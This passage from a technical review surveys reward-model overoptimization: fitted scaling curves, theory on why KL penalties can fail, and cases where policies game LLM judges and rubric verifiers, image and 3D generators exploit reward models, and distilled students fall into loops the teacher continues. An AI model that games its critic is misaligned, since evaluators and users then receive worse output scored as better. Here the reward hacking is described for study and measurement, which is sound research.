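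They optimized against the critic in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest critic score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, and most of their runs used no KL penalty. For both, they measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the initial policy, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, so n = 1,000 corresponds to about 6 nats.

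With d = √KL, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and they differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization counteracts that improvement. Earlier sections also use β for the weight of the KL penalty, which is a different quantity.

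Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they expect it to fail when d is very small.

### Where quality peaks

Setting the derivative to zero gives the distance at which quality is highest. For best-of-n,

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β)

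and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning,

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gain is β exp(α/β − 1).

Gao and colleagues published their coefficients only as plots, so these numbers are invented. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 148 samples. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, reinforcement learning peaks at d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats. Lowering β to 0.4 moves that peak to d = 4.5, or 20 nats. The value of d at which reinforcement learning peaks depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest improvement in the critic can allow much more optimization.

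The formulas also predict how far past the peak quality falls back to its starting level, as a multiple of the peak's distance that doesn't depend on the coefficients. For best-of-n the multiple is two, which means four times the KL. In the example that is 16 nats, or about 24 million samples per prompt, so hardly anyone would get there by accident. For reinforcement learning the multiple is e ≈ 2.7. Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaks after 1,000 steps would therefore lose all of its gain after about 2,700.

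### What changed the curves

Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the models grew. More data also helped, but only above roughly 2,000 comparisons; below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did.

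A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. But the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between critic score and gold score was about the same.

The KL penalty did not improve quality at a given distance from the initial policy. Runs with the penalty had a higher critic score at that distance but the same gold score. The penalty made the policy converge sooner, and Gao and colleagues compare its effect to stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

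They also considered whether random error in the critic could explain the fall in quality. Suppose that the critic's score equals true quality plus independent error, that both follow normal distributions, and that both average zero. Then

E[quality | score] = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and the noise in the critic's score have equal variance, half of every gain in score is a gain in quality. This noise makes the score overstate quality, but it can't make quality fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike the critic's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the critic might keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping.

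### What has held up since 2022

Quality can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on preferred and rejected replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve d(α − β log d) also fits these methods, with quality measured by win rate as judged by GPT-4. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for reply length changed the tradeoff between KL and quality but didn't remove the overoptimization.

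Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, based on experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The exact form is uncertain because, for their smallest critic, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), though √M fitted much worse (0.803).

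Their theory limits the gain to

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the allowed KL, σ the spread of true quality, and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information. The critic in their proof is right on average about the responses it selects, so the theory predicts a plateau and does not explain the decline. Their experiments only selected or reweighted existing samples and didn't train a policy.

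Newer systems often use a language model as the critic. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical and science questions, each with a rubric, or checklist of criteria for a good answer. Another language model, the verifier, judged which criteria each answer met. They used three frontier models from different companies as an independent check.

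With GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. In the medical runs, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% at the end. With a stronger verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark that neither the verifier nor the panel had scored, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

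Optimizing against a learned critic doesn't always improve quality at first. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports training small policies on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with known answers. The critic, or judge, was a language model that received the problem and a proposed solution but not the correct answer. With a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 68% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy started and ended at 33%. In one typical accepted solution, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

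None of Wang's 12 combinations of policy and judge gained more than four percentage points in accuracy on average. Directly rewarding correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that policy could have improved with a better signal. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with this direct reward. Wang distinguishes this result from the pattern Gao and colleagues found. In Wang's experiments, the judges accepted many wrong answers from the start, and training made such answers more common.

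A critic's accuracy on a fixed test set is also an unreliable guide to how well it trains a policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models to judge pairs of stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only a verdict. On human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with a verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold evaluator. One reasoning judge became worse at training policies as its agreement with the gold evaluator rose from 79.2% to 82.3%. The two kinds of judge had different training methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

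### When a KL penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty, meant to keep a policy from moving too far, can fail completely to prevent overoptimization when the critic's errors have heavy tails. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) An error distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

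Suppose that under the reference model the score exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy that raises this probability to 1/t, and otherwise behaves as before, adds at least about 1 to its average score. This costs

KL ≈ (2 log t − 1)/t

which is 0.013 nats for t = 1,000 and 0.00003 nats for t = 1,000,000. The more extreme the error, the cheaper it is to exploit. If the high scores are pure error, true quality doesn't improve at all. With a thin tail, where the probability is e^(−t), the same change costs almost 1 nat for any large t.

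Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises quality without bound if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. These findings don't explain the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors there depended on quality.

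One of their examples shows how this could work. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs have none. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. These assumptions imply that the 37% of outputs that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but the 1.8% that score above 4 average only 0.32. Very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs, because only those have errors. As selection becomes stricter still, the average eventually climbs towards 1 (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0). If the errors were independent of quality, it would rise without limit.

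Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for a different penalty. They start from a critic whose scores have a positive correlation r with true quality on the reference policy's outputs. They call it reward hacking when optimizing that critic produces a policy worse than the reference. Write G for the gain in true quality and G̃ for the gain in critic score, each in standard deviations over the reference policy's outputs. Their bound is

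G ≥ (1/r) [ G̃ − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ]

where χ² = E_π[ π/π_ref − 1 ] is another measure of how far the policy π has moved from the reference. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 4, the critic's score has to rise by more than 1.2 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any real improvement.

The χ² divergence grows much faster than KL when a policy makes rare outputs common. An output that becomes 1,000 times more likely contributes log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to the KL average but 999 to the χ² average. In the heavy-tailed example above, KL shrinks towards zero as t grows, while χ² grows roughly in proportion to t. A χ² penalty would therefore penalize policies that a KL penalty barely affects.

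In practice, the KL and χ² penalties performed similarly. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the reference policy scored 16.37 according to a larger reward model, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Both penalties prevented the collapse, which fits Gao and colleagues' comparison to early stopping, since penalties and early stopping both keep the policy from moving too far.

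A stronger penalty can also limit how much training improves the policy. When Raychev and colleagues lowered DPO's β, which acts as the KL-penalty weight, from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 points on a scale based on pairwise wins.

### Distance is only a rough guide

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimizing a language model against a critic: training its weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt. If the critic's error on any output lies within a range of width M, its average overestimate of the policy can change by at most M√(KL/2). The bound applies to all three methods if KL is measured between outputs. Limiting the number of words changed in a prompt doesn't limit this KL, because a one-line instruction can change behaviour completely. In one production system Wahi describes, a revised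 prompt raised a judge's approval of the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

The bound gives only a maximum, so a policy that has moved further can still have a smaller overestimate. In Wahi's example, three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but the critic gives the second a score of 1. Moving the policy towards the first output produces a KL of 0.28 and lowers the critic's average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15. Shifting it slightly towards the second output instead produces a KL of only 0.013 but raises the overestimate to 0.40.

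A second example, with five outputs, reproduces both patterns from the experiments. When the critic overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n raises the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.68 at n = 8, but the average falls to 0.29 by n = 100 and eventually approaches 0.10. When the critic overrates a common, worthless output, quality falls from the start, much as it did with Wang's weaker judges. Wahi ran no new experiments on language models, but the examples show why a KL limit that is safe for one critic may be useless for another.

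Best-of-n can only return outputs that the initial policy could produce, however rarely, which gives it some protection against overoptimization. Score distillation lacks this protection because it can reach any object that the 3D representation allows, including ones whose renderings look unlike any photograph.

### Measured curves and visible faults

The 3D literature mostly lacks curves like those of Gao and colleagues. One obstacle is that KL can't measure distance for a single object, because each rendering is one point and the KL between two different points is infinite. The critic's own objective may be a better measure, since Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike when plotted against the critic's score than against KL.

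Faults in 3D objects are easy to see, but the gold evaluator in the language-model experiments is usually another model, whose mistakes are easy to overlook. Gao and colleagues print replies to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The critic's highest-scoring reply among 10 samples was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and among 30,000 it was one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold evaluator therefore scored a wrong answer above the correct one, though a single riddle proves little about the average curves.

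Gao and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model's scores as the truth also leaves out any difference between those scores and what people want. A larger evaluator isn't safe to optimize directly either. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a language model on their "true" reward because they found that enough optimization could exploit it.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) partly defends the method. A fixed bias in the gold judge shifts its whole curve up or down, so it can't make the gold score fall while the critic's score rises. This holds only if the bias is the same for every output. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus noise plus a bias that depends on the answer, such as a preference for long ones. If the gold judge has that kind of bias, its curve can bend as the policy changes,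 even if true quality stays the same. If the critic has the same bias, both curves can rise while quality falls.

Raychev and colleagues' results may reflect a bias shared by the critics and the gold evaluator, which was itself a verdict-only judge from the same model family. When a different, larger model compared the best stories, the verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge began with the same line. A reader would notice this after a few stories, but a judge that compares two stories at a time can miss it, much as a critic that scores one view at a time can miss the Janus problem.

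Mahmoud and colleagues found a fault that replacing the judge alone didn't expose. Even with the stronger verifier, frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers when they applied the rubric, but preferred the answers of the model before training when they rated overall quality without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Poole and colleagues exposed the weak shapes of Dream Fields in a similar way, by removing the colour instead of only changing the version of CLIP.

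## Image and 3D generators trained on reward models

Image and 3D generators trained on reward models are the closest comparison with score distillation because they have both visible outputs and a preference score. They also let researchers swap one critic for another. If a fault persists after the swap, the first critic's particular errors can't be the only cause. This reasoning holds only if the fault has the same origin in both cases, and two pictures can be oversaturated for different reasons.

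### Two routes from a reward to a generator

A reward model's score r(x, y), for a picture x and a caption y, comes from a neural network, so engineers can compute ∂r/∂x, the change to each pixel that would raise the score fastest. The backpropagation route carries this through the last denoising steps into the generator's weights φ:

∇_φ r = (∂r/∂x)(∂x/∂φ)

The policy-gradient route needs only the number. It treats every denoising step as an action and makes the steps that led to high scores more likely:

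∇_φ E[r] = E[ r(x_0, y) Σ_t ∇_φ log p_φ(x_{t−1} | x_t, y) ]

Here x_0 is the finished picture and x_t is the noisy picture at step t. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO are recent versions for flow-matching models, a type of generator. According to *OuroReward* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), both methods add randomness to the sampling path so that training can compare several outputs for the same caption.

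Policy gradients, like best-of-n sampling, can reinforce only what the generator already produces by chance, whereas backpropagation through the reward model, like SDS, can push towards pixel patterns that no sample contained.

### Backpropagation: the faults depend on the reward model

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo by backpropagating through its last two denoising steps. They used four reward models, collected damaged pictures from each, and had a vision-language model summarize the damage.

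| Reward model | Agreement with human choices | Typical damage |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.3% | Pixelated texture, lost detail, blur |
| HPS | 72.9% | Severe oversaturation, distorted sharpness, vertical stripes |
| ICT | 87.6% | Overly smooth transitions, loss of depth |
| HP | 88.5% | Edge artifacts, oversaturated colour transitions |

The generator and the training method stayed the same, so the differences in damage come from the reward models. In score distillation, by contrast, the colours change with the guidance weight even though the critic stays the same, and ordinary sampling gives natural colours. The oversaturation caused by HPS and HP therefore looks like that of SDS but has a different immediate cause.

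The two could still share a mechanism. If people prefer slightly vivid pictures, a reward model can learn this correctly, and an optimizer with no limit will make pictures more vivid than they like, much as strong guidance overshoots in the strawberry example. Plotting saturation against reward would help to settle this, but Ba and colleagues give only descriptions. The smoothness caused by ICT is harder to match to the smoothness in SDS, which in theory comes from maximizing likelihood, because the reward loss contains no likelihood.

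Other reward models can detect some of the damage. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. A generator trained on HPS scored higher than the original model on HPS for 88.3% of prompts, but on CLIP for only 37.1%.

It isn't always clear which critic caused the damage. For one prompt, human experts saw damage from HPS starting at step 200, but the average HPS score fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500, when overoptimizing HPS should have raised it.

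### Reward ceilings that differ by prompt

Ba and colleagues attribute part of the problem to differences in the highest score each prompt can reach. They generated 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of ICT scores differed between prompts. A good picture of a plain object may never score as high as a good picture of a landscape. If the generator is trained to reach the landscape's score on both, it can do so for the plain object only by exploiting the reward model.

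The loss they criticize, however, doesn't impose a target. It has the form

L = C − Σ_k w_k r_k(x)

where C is a constant supposed to represent the highest possible reward and w_k is the weight on reward model k. The constant disappears from the gradient, so changing it, even separately for each prompt, can't affect training. The more basic fault is that the loss rewards higher scores without end. Ceilings matter only if the loss has a point at which it stops pushing.

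Ba and colleagues tested such a loss as a baseline, penalizing the squared distance between each reward and an estimated ceiling for the prompt. The new picture beat the original model's picture on all four rewards for only 10.8% of prompts, compared with 12.4% to 13.4% for fixed mixtures of the rewards without ceilings. It lost on all four for 6.7% of prompts, compared with 2.6% to 3.7% for the mixtures.

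Besides setting ceilings, the full method finds the Pareto frontier among 50 pictures for each prompt. A picture is on the frontier if no other picture scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Training then pulls new pictures' scores towards this frontier, using optimal transport to match the two sets of scores. Every 100 steps, a vision-language model checks for damage. It removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, each time returning to an earlier checkpoint. Once only ICT and HP remained, the targets came from the best pictures in the current batch, so they could keep rising.

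This method won on all four rewards for 17.1% of prompts and lost on all four for 2.4%. Ten annotators preferred its pictures in 79.6% of comparisons with one of the fixed mixtures, but in only 68.8% of comparisons with the squared-distance baseline. So people may have liked the squared-distance baseline more than the automatic scores suggest, though nobody compared the two baselines directly. HP alone won on all four rewards for 13.7% of prompts, slightly more than any fixed mixture, so adding weaker critics didn't help by itself.

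### Policy gradients: different damage at the same score

When methods are compared after equal training time, one that learns slowly can look resistant to overoptimization. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Explore or Converge?* by training each method until its pictures reached an aesthetic score near 6.0, up from 5.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and then comparing the pictures on other measures. The table gives four of their six baselines and their own method, stage-guided optimization.

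| Method | Aesthetic score (trained on) | PickScore | FID (lower is better) | Perceptual distance between pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.51 | 21.29 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 20.99 | 95.2 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 21.12 | 63.3 | 0.643 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 21.31 | 101.4 | 0.517 |
| B2Diff | 6.03 | 21.09 | 53.3 | 0.647 |
| Stage-guided | 5.97 | 21.56 | 49.4 | 0.653 |

All the methods optimized the same critic to about the same aesthetic score, and the small differences in score are unlikely to explain FIDs that range from 49 to 101. The critic alone therefore can't account for how much damage each method caused. The baselines often settled on a few high-scoring patterns, with similar backgrounds and layouts. TDPO's images also stopped matching their captions as its reward rose.

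Yan and colleagues attribute the lost variety to the usual practice of giving every denoising step the same final reward, but the objective itself is a more likely cause. Without a penalty, the average reward is highest when the generator always produces the best-scoring picture for a caption. The policy-gradient formula above is the exact gradient of that average, so sharing the reward makes the updates noisy without changing what they optimize on average. This explains slow learning better than lost variety. SDS on a single object also has no term that favours spread, so lost variety is a closer match between the two settings than oversaturation is.

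The stage-guided method changes the reward during denoising. It rewards early steps for moving away from the initial noise, gives middle steps the aesthetic reward plus an exploration bonus, and penalizes late steps for moving away from the original model's picture for the same caption. FID appears to use the original model's pictures as its reference, so the late penalty partly trains the model for a good FID.

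The scores from other reward models are more independent evidence. The stage-guided method raised PickScore above the original model's level and ImageReward from 0.916 to 0.998, while DDPO lowered both. HPS fell from 0.280 to 0.278. When Yan and colleagues optimised the aesthetic score towards 7 and beyond, their method's other scores began to decline too. They didn't measure saturation or gloss, so their comparison can't show whether policy gradients produce the same colours as SDS.

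### Adding a reward to score distillation

DreamReward, a 2024 method, adds a reward directly to the SDS update. As Leng and colleagues describe it, the bracketed term becomes

ε_φ(z_t; y, t) − λ ∂r/∂x − ε

so each step also moves the rendering x in the direction that raises the reward, with strength λ. The reward model, Reward3D, is a version of ImageReward fine-tuned for 3D. It scores four views together and takes the camera positions into account.

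Leng and colleagues object that reward models learn from clean pictures. During score distillation they instead receive the diffusion model's estimate of a clean picture, which is blurry when the noise is strong. The pixel gradient can then conflict with the denoising direction and leave floating artifacts. Their method, *Preference Score Distillation*, turns the preference into a form of guidance:

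1. Add two different noise draws to the same rendering.
2. Estimate the clean picture from each, and let the reward model choose the better one.
3. Add the difference between the diffusion model's predictions for the winner and the loser to the usual update.

The justification rearranges the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty to get r = β log(p*/p_ref) plus a constant. A difference between reward gradients then becomes a difference between scores, which a diffusion model can predict. The derivation is loose because it substitutes the frozen diffusion model for the optimal model p* and drops the p_ref terms.

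Leng and colleagues scale the new term to the length of the guidance term and multiply it by 1/(1 + e^Δr), where Δr is the winner's lead in reward. Because the lead is never negative, the new term is at most half as long as the guidance term, so an extreme score can't dominate the update.

The method's second part has no such limit. It adjusts the numerical representation of the negative prompt by backpropagating the reward. On 40 difficult prompts, this part produced nearly all of the improvement in 3D:

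| Setting | HPSv2.1 (trained on) | ImageReward | PickScore | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVDream alone | 0.20 | −0.63 | 19.22 | 8.39 |
| Preference guidance only | 0.20 | −0.60 | 19.28 | 8.51 |
| Both parts | 0.23 | −0.25 | 19.99 | 10.12 |
| Both parts, four times the learning rate | 0.24 | −0.49 | 19.85 | 9.98 |

The higher learning rate raised the score used for training but lowered the other three scores. This is better evidence of overoptimization in 3D than the single prompt described earlier. It also shows that avoiding pixel gradients on the rendering isn't enough to prevent it if the reward can still be backpropagated another way.

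When both methods used Reward3D as the critic, *Preference Score Distillation* scored 90.6 on questions about the prompt's content and DreamReward scored 74.4, while their ImageReward scores were nearly equal at 1.80 and 1.78. How the optimizer uses a reward therefore matters even when the reward model is the same. Leng and colleagues also report better geometry, with surface direction agreeing with an estimate from the picture on 81.0% of pixels, against 70.4% for DreamReward. That comparison, however, used a different reward model for each method.

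Chachy, Yariv and Benaim (2025), in *RewardSDS*, avoid reward gradients altogether. At each step they draw N noise samples, denoise each one, score the results, and weight the SDS updates accordingly:

(1/N) Σ_i w_i w(t) ( ε_φ(z_t^i; y, t) − ε^i ) ∂x/∂θ

Each noise draw pushes the rendering in a slightly different direction, and *RewardSDS* gives more weight to the draws with high rewards. The reward model thus only reweights directions that come from the diffusion model and can't introduce a pixel pattern of its own. For 2D images, the supplement to a later version of *RewardSDS* lists the usual settings as ten samples per step, with weights of 0.9 for the best two, −0.1 for the worst two and zero for the rest. One image took 37 minutes, compared with 45 seconds for plain SDS.

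The results also depended on the choice of reward model. On 25 prompts for 2D images, training on each of three reward models gave the best result on that model's own score. Training on the aesthetic score lowered the CLIP score from 27.93 to 27.30, while training on ImageReward raised all the scores. In 3D, training on the aesthetic score added bushes to a scene and shifted the colours in two examples. These changes seem to come from what the aesthetic model scores highly, because the same method didn't produce them with ImageReward.

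An imperfect critic can still help. ImageReward sometimes miscounts objects, but using it raised the share of pictures with the right number of objects from 29.4% to 76.4%. The share with correct spatial relations, such as "on the left of", rose from 31.6% to 57.8%. The two tests used 36 prompts in total. In 3D, people's realism ratings for NeRFs rose from 3.14 to 3.79 on a five-point scale.

These results provide little evidence about repeated faces. Most of the 3D comparisons used MVDream, which already produced no defective objects in Fei and colleagues' count. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that the Janus problem remains when they distill Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their usual reward model, HPSv2.1, also scores one view at a time.

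### Reinforcement learning for 3D generators

Cui and colleagues replaced the diffusion prior with reward models as the critic. They used reinforcement learning to fine-tune TRELLIS and Hunyuan3D-2.1, two generators already trained on 3D data. The reward models scored renderings from six directions for text alignment, geometry, texture and overall quality. The researchers trained on 8,000 prompts and tested on 1,000 others, using several evaluators that were not used in training.

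Their method, *OuroReward*, optimizes these four qualities mostly one after another, in an order based on short trial runs that show which qualities improve together. Training moves to the next quality when the current one stops improving. A second component selects prompts of suitable difficulty.

With Hunyuan3D-2.1, the standard algorithm GRPO raised the training reward, HyperScore, from 3.63 to 3.91 but lowered ImageReward from 0.519 to 0.498 and a vision-language model's rating from 6.90 to 6.59. Another algorithm, DiffusionNFT, combined with *OuroReward*, raised all three scores, HyperScore to 4.62, ImageReward to 0.745 and the vision-language model's rating to 7.34. The larger gain in HyperScore therefore didn't come with more damage to the other two scores, which agrees with Yan and colleagues' comparison of image generators.

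Cui and colleagues also changed the critic while keeping TRELLIS, DiffusionNFT and *OuroReward*. The critics included Uni3D, which compares a 3D shape with text directly, and Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model.

| Trained on | Uni3D | Qwen3-VL | HyperScore | Rank2Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.254 | 6.48 | 3.47 | 3.71 |
| Uni3D | 0.540 | 6.50 | 3.58 | 3.73 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.263 | 7.85 | 3.64 | 3.87 |
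| HyperScore | 0.266 | 6.84 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Rank2Score | 0.267 | 6.98 | 3.65 | 4.53 |

Training on a critic raised that critic's score far more than the other scores. Training on Uni3D, for example, more than doubled its score but raised the rest by about 3% or less. The same pattern appeared with all four critics, so one critic's peculiar errors can't be the only explanation. Optimization seems to favour whatever is specific to the chosen critic. None of the other scores fell, so this is specialization and not yet overoptimization.

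When Cui and colleagues averaged the four rewards or reweighted them during training, some objects had duplicated ears and others had missing parts. These faults look like those of score distillation, but the single-view explanation doesn't directly apply because these reward models received six views. The published examples don't show whether the generator already made such errors before training or the reward models overlooked them.

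### How independent the evaluators are

As in the language-model experiments, the critic and the evaluator may share biases. For example, DreamReward's critic, Reward3D, is derived from ImageReward. In Leng and colleagues' test on 200 prompts, DreamReward scored 1.78 on ImageReward, while *Preference Score Distillation* trained with HPSv2.1 scored 0.12. On MPS, a different preference model, DreamReward scored slightly lower, at 10.19 to 10.26. The relationship between Reward3D and ImageReward probably explains much of DreamReward's large lead on ImageReward.

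Ba and colleagues call ICT and HP strong partly because they predict human choices well on Pick-High, a dataset from the same earlier paper as both models. Cui and colleagues' prompts draw on the benchmarks introduced with HyperScore and Rank2Score, which may make those two critics look more reliable than they would on unfamiliar prompts. Replacing one such critic with another can't rule out an error that both learned from similar data.

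Human judgements avoid this problem. In Cui and colleagues' study, participants ranked objects for 300 prompts. When HyperScore was the reward for TRELLIS, DiffusionNFT with *OuroReward* came first in 62.3% of cases. The four trained versions' first-place shares add up to 100%, so the untrained generator was apparently not among the choices. The ranking therefore shows which training method people preferred, but not whether any of them improved on the original model.

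## Policies trained against a frozen generative model

Reinforcement learning can also use a frozen generative model as its critic, as score distillation does. Language-model developers do this to train a small model from a large one, and robotics researchers do it to train a simulated body to move like the people in motion recordings.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a student language model writes a response to a prompt. A frozen teacher model then computes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word), given the prompt and the tokens before it. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a standard part of training recent open-weight models such as Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Older forms of distillation train the student on texts it didn't write, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning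 on final answers uses the student's own responses but provides only one score per response, while the teacher provides a probability for every token.

Write o_t for the token at position t, s_t for the prompt and all the tokens before it, q for the student's probabilities and p for the teacher's. Training minimizes the reverse KL divergence over whole responses:

KL(q ‖ p) = E_{o∼q} [ Σ_t log( q(o_t | s_t) / p(o_t | s_t) ) ]

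The signal for each token is

a_t = log( p(o_t | s_t) / q(o_t | s_t) )

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. A positive signal makes the token more likely.

SDS also compares a frozen model's prediction with a description of the current output. In both methods, the frozen model predicts from context that the optimized system produced, which is a noised rendering in SDS and the student's own text in on-policy distillation. VSD is a closer match because its second model plays the role of q. On-policy distillation needs no second model because q can be computed exactly from the student. The student is also a distribution whose spread can change, so the objective is lowest when q equals p and the student has all of the teacher's variety. SDS on a single object moves toward a peak even with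 a perfect critic, but this can't explain failures of on-policy distillation.

The usual update, however, multiplies the gradient of log q(o_t | s_t) by a_t alone, which ignores how a token affects later agreement between the two models. The full gradient would use the sum of a_t and all later signals, because each token changes the context for the tokens after it. SDS similarly drops the derivative through the diffusion network, which describes how the critic's prediction would change with the rendering.

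### Loops that the teacher continues

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of responses containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% afterwards. One response kept repeating the line "You are a helpful assistant." The two models' most probable next tokens matched every time, and the median KL divergence between their predictions was 0.0004 nats, so the teacher provided almost no corrective signal.

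Yu and colleagues tested how the teacher responds to repetition by building prefixes from different numbers of copies of the repeating text in naturally occurring loops. Sixteen copies reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63 and made the teacher's predictions more certain. They then cut off looping responses 200 tokens after the loop began and let the teacher write the next 256 tokens. The teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases, where a continuation counted as looping if at least 80% of its eight-token sequences had already appeared in the last part of the student's text.

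The test always took the teacher's most probable token, which probably overstates the problem. If the teacher gave a 2% chance of leaving the loop at each repetition, this procedure would never leave it, while ordinary sampling would do so after 50 repetitions on average. The teacher may therefore still provide some corrective signal that the test can't detect.

Yu and colleagues call the failure "student-induced teacher hacking", because the student lowers the measured divergence by changing the teacher's context. An example with partly invented numbers shows how the full objective could reward this. Suppose that starting a loop adds 10 nats of divergence and that every later token adds the 0.0004 nats measured above. A looping response of 7,168 tokens, the limit during training, then totals about 13 nats. A real solution of 300 tokens totals 15 nats if the student differs from the teacher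 by 0.05 nats per token, so the objective favors the loop. The loop's advantage is larger for a weaker student, which differs more from the teacher on real solutions.

But the usual update doesn't give a token credit for making later tokens agree with the teacher, so it can't reward the student for entering a loop in this way. Agreement with the teacher is therefore a much better explanation for why loops persist than for why they become more common. Yu and colleagues only conjecture about the cause. Unstable updates are one candidate, since the most negative 1% of tokens contributed nearly half of the gradient. Some responses also went wrong within the first few tokens, before there was any repetition to agree on. The student answered one competition problem by writing a job title and a timestamp 1,322 times.

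### What the remedy changed

Yu and colleagues' method, TIDE, treats two kinds of disagreement differently. The first kind consists of tokens that the student writes but the teacher considers very unlikely. Their signal a_t has no lower limit, so TIDE replaces it with

h(a_t) = 2( exp(a_t/2) − 1 )

which stays close to a_t for small disagreements but never falls below −2. Averaged over the student's tokens, this gives the gradient of another measure of distance between distributions, the squared Hellinger distance.

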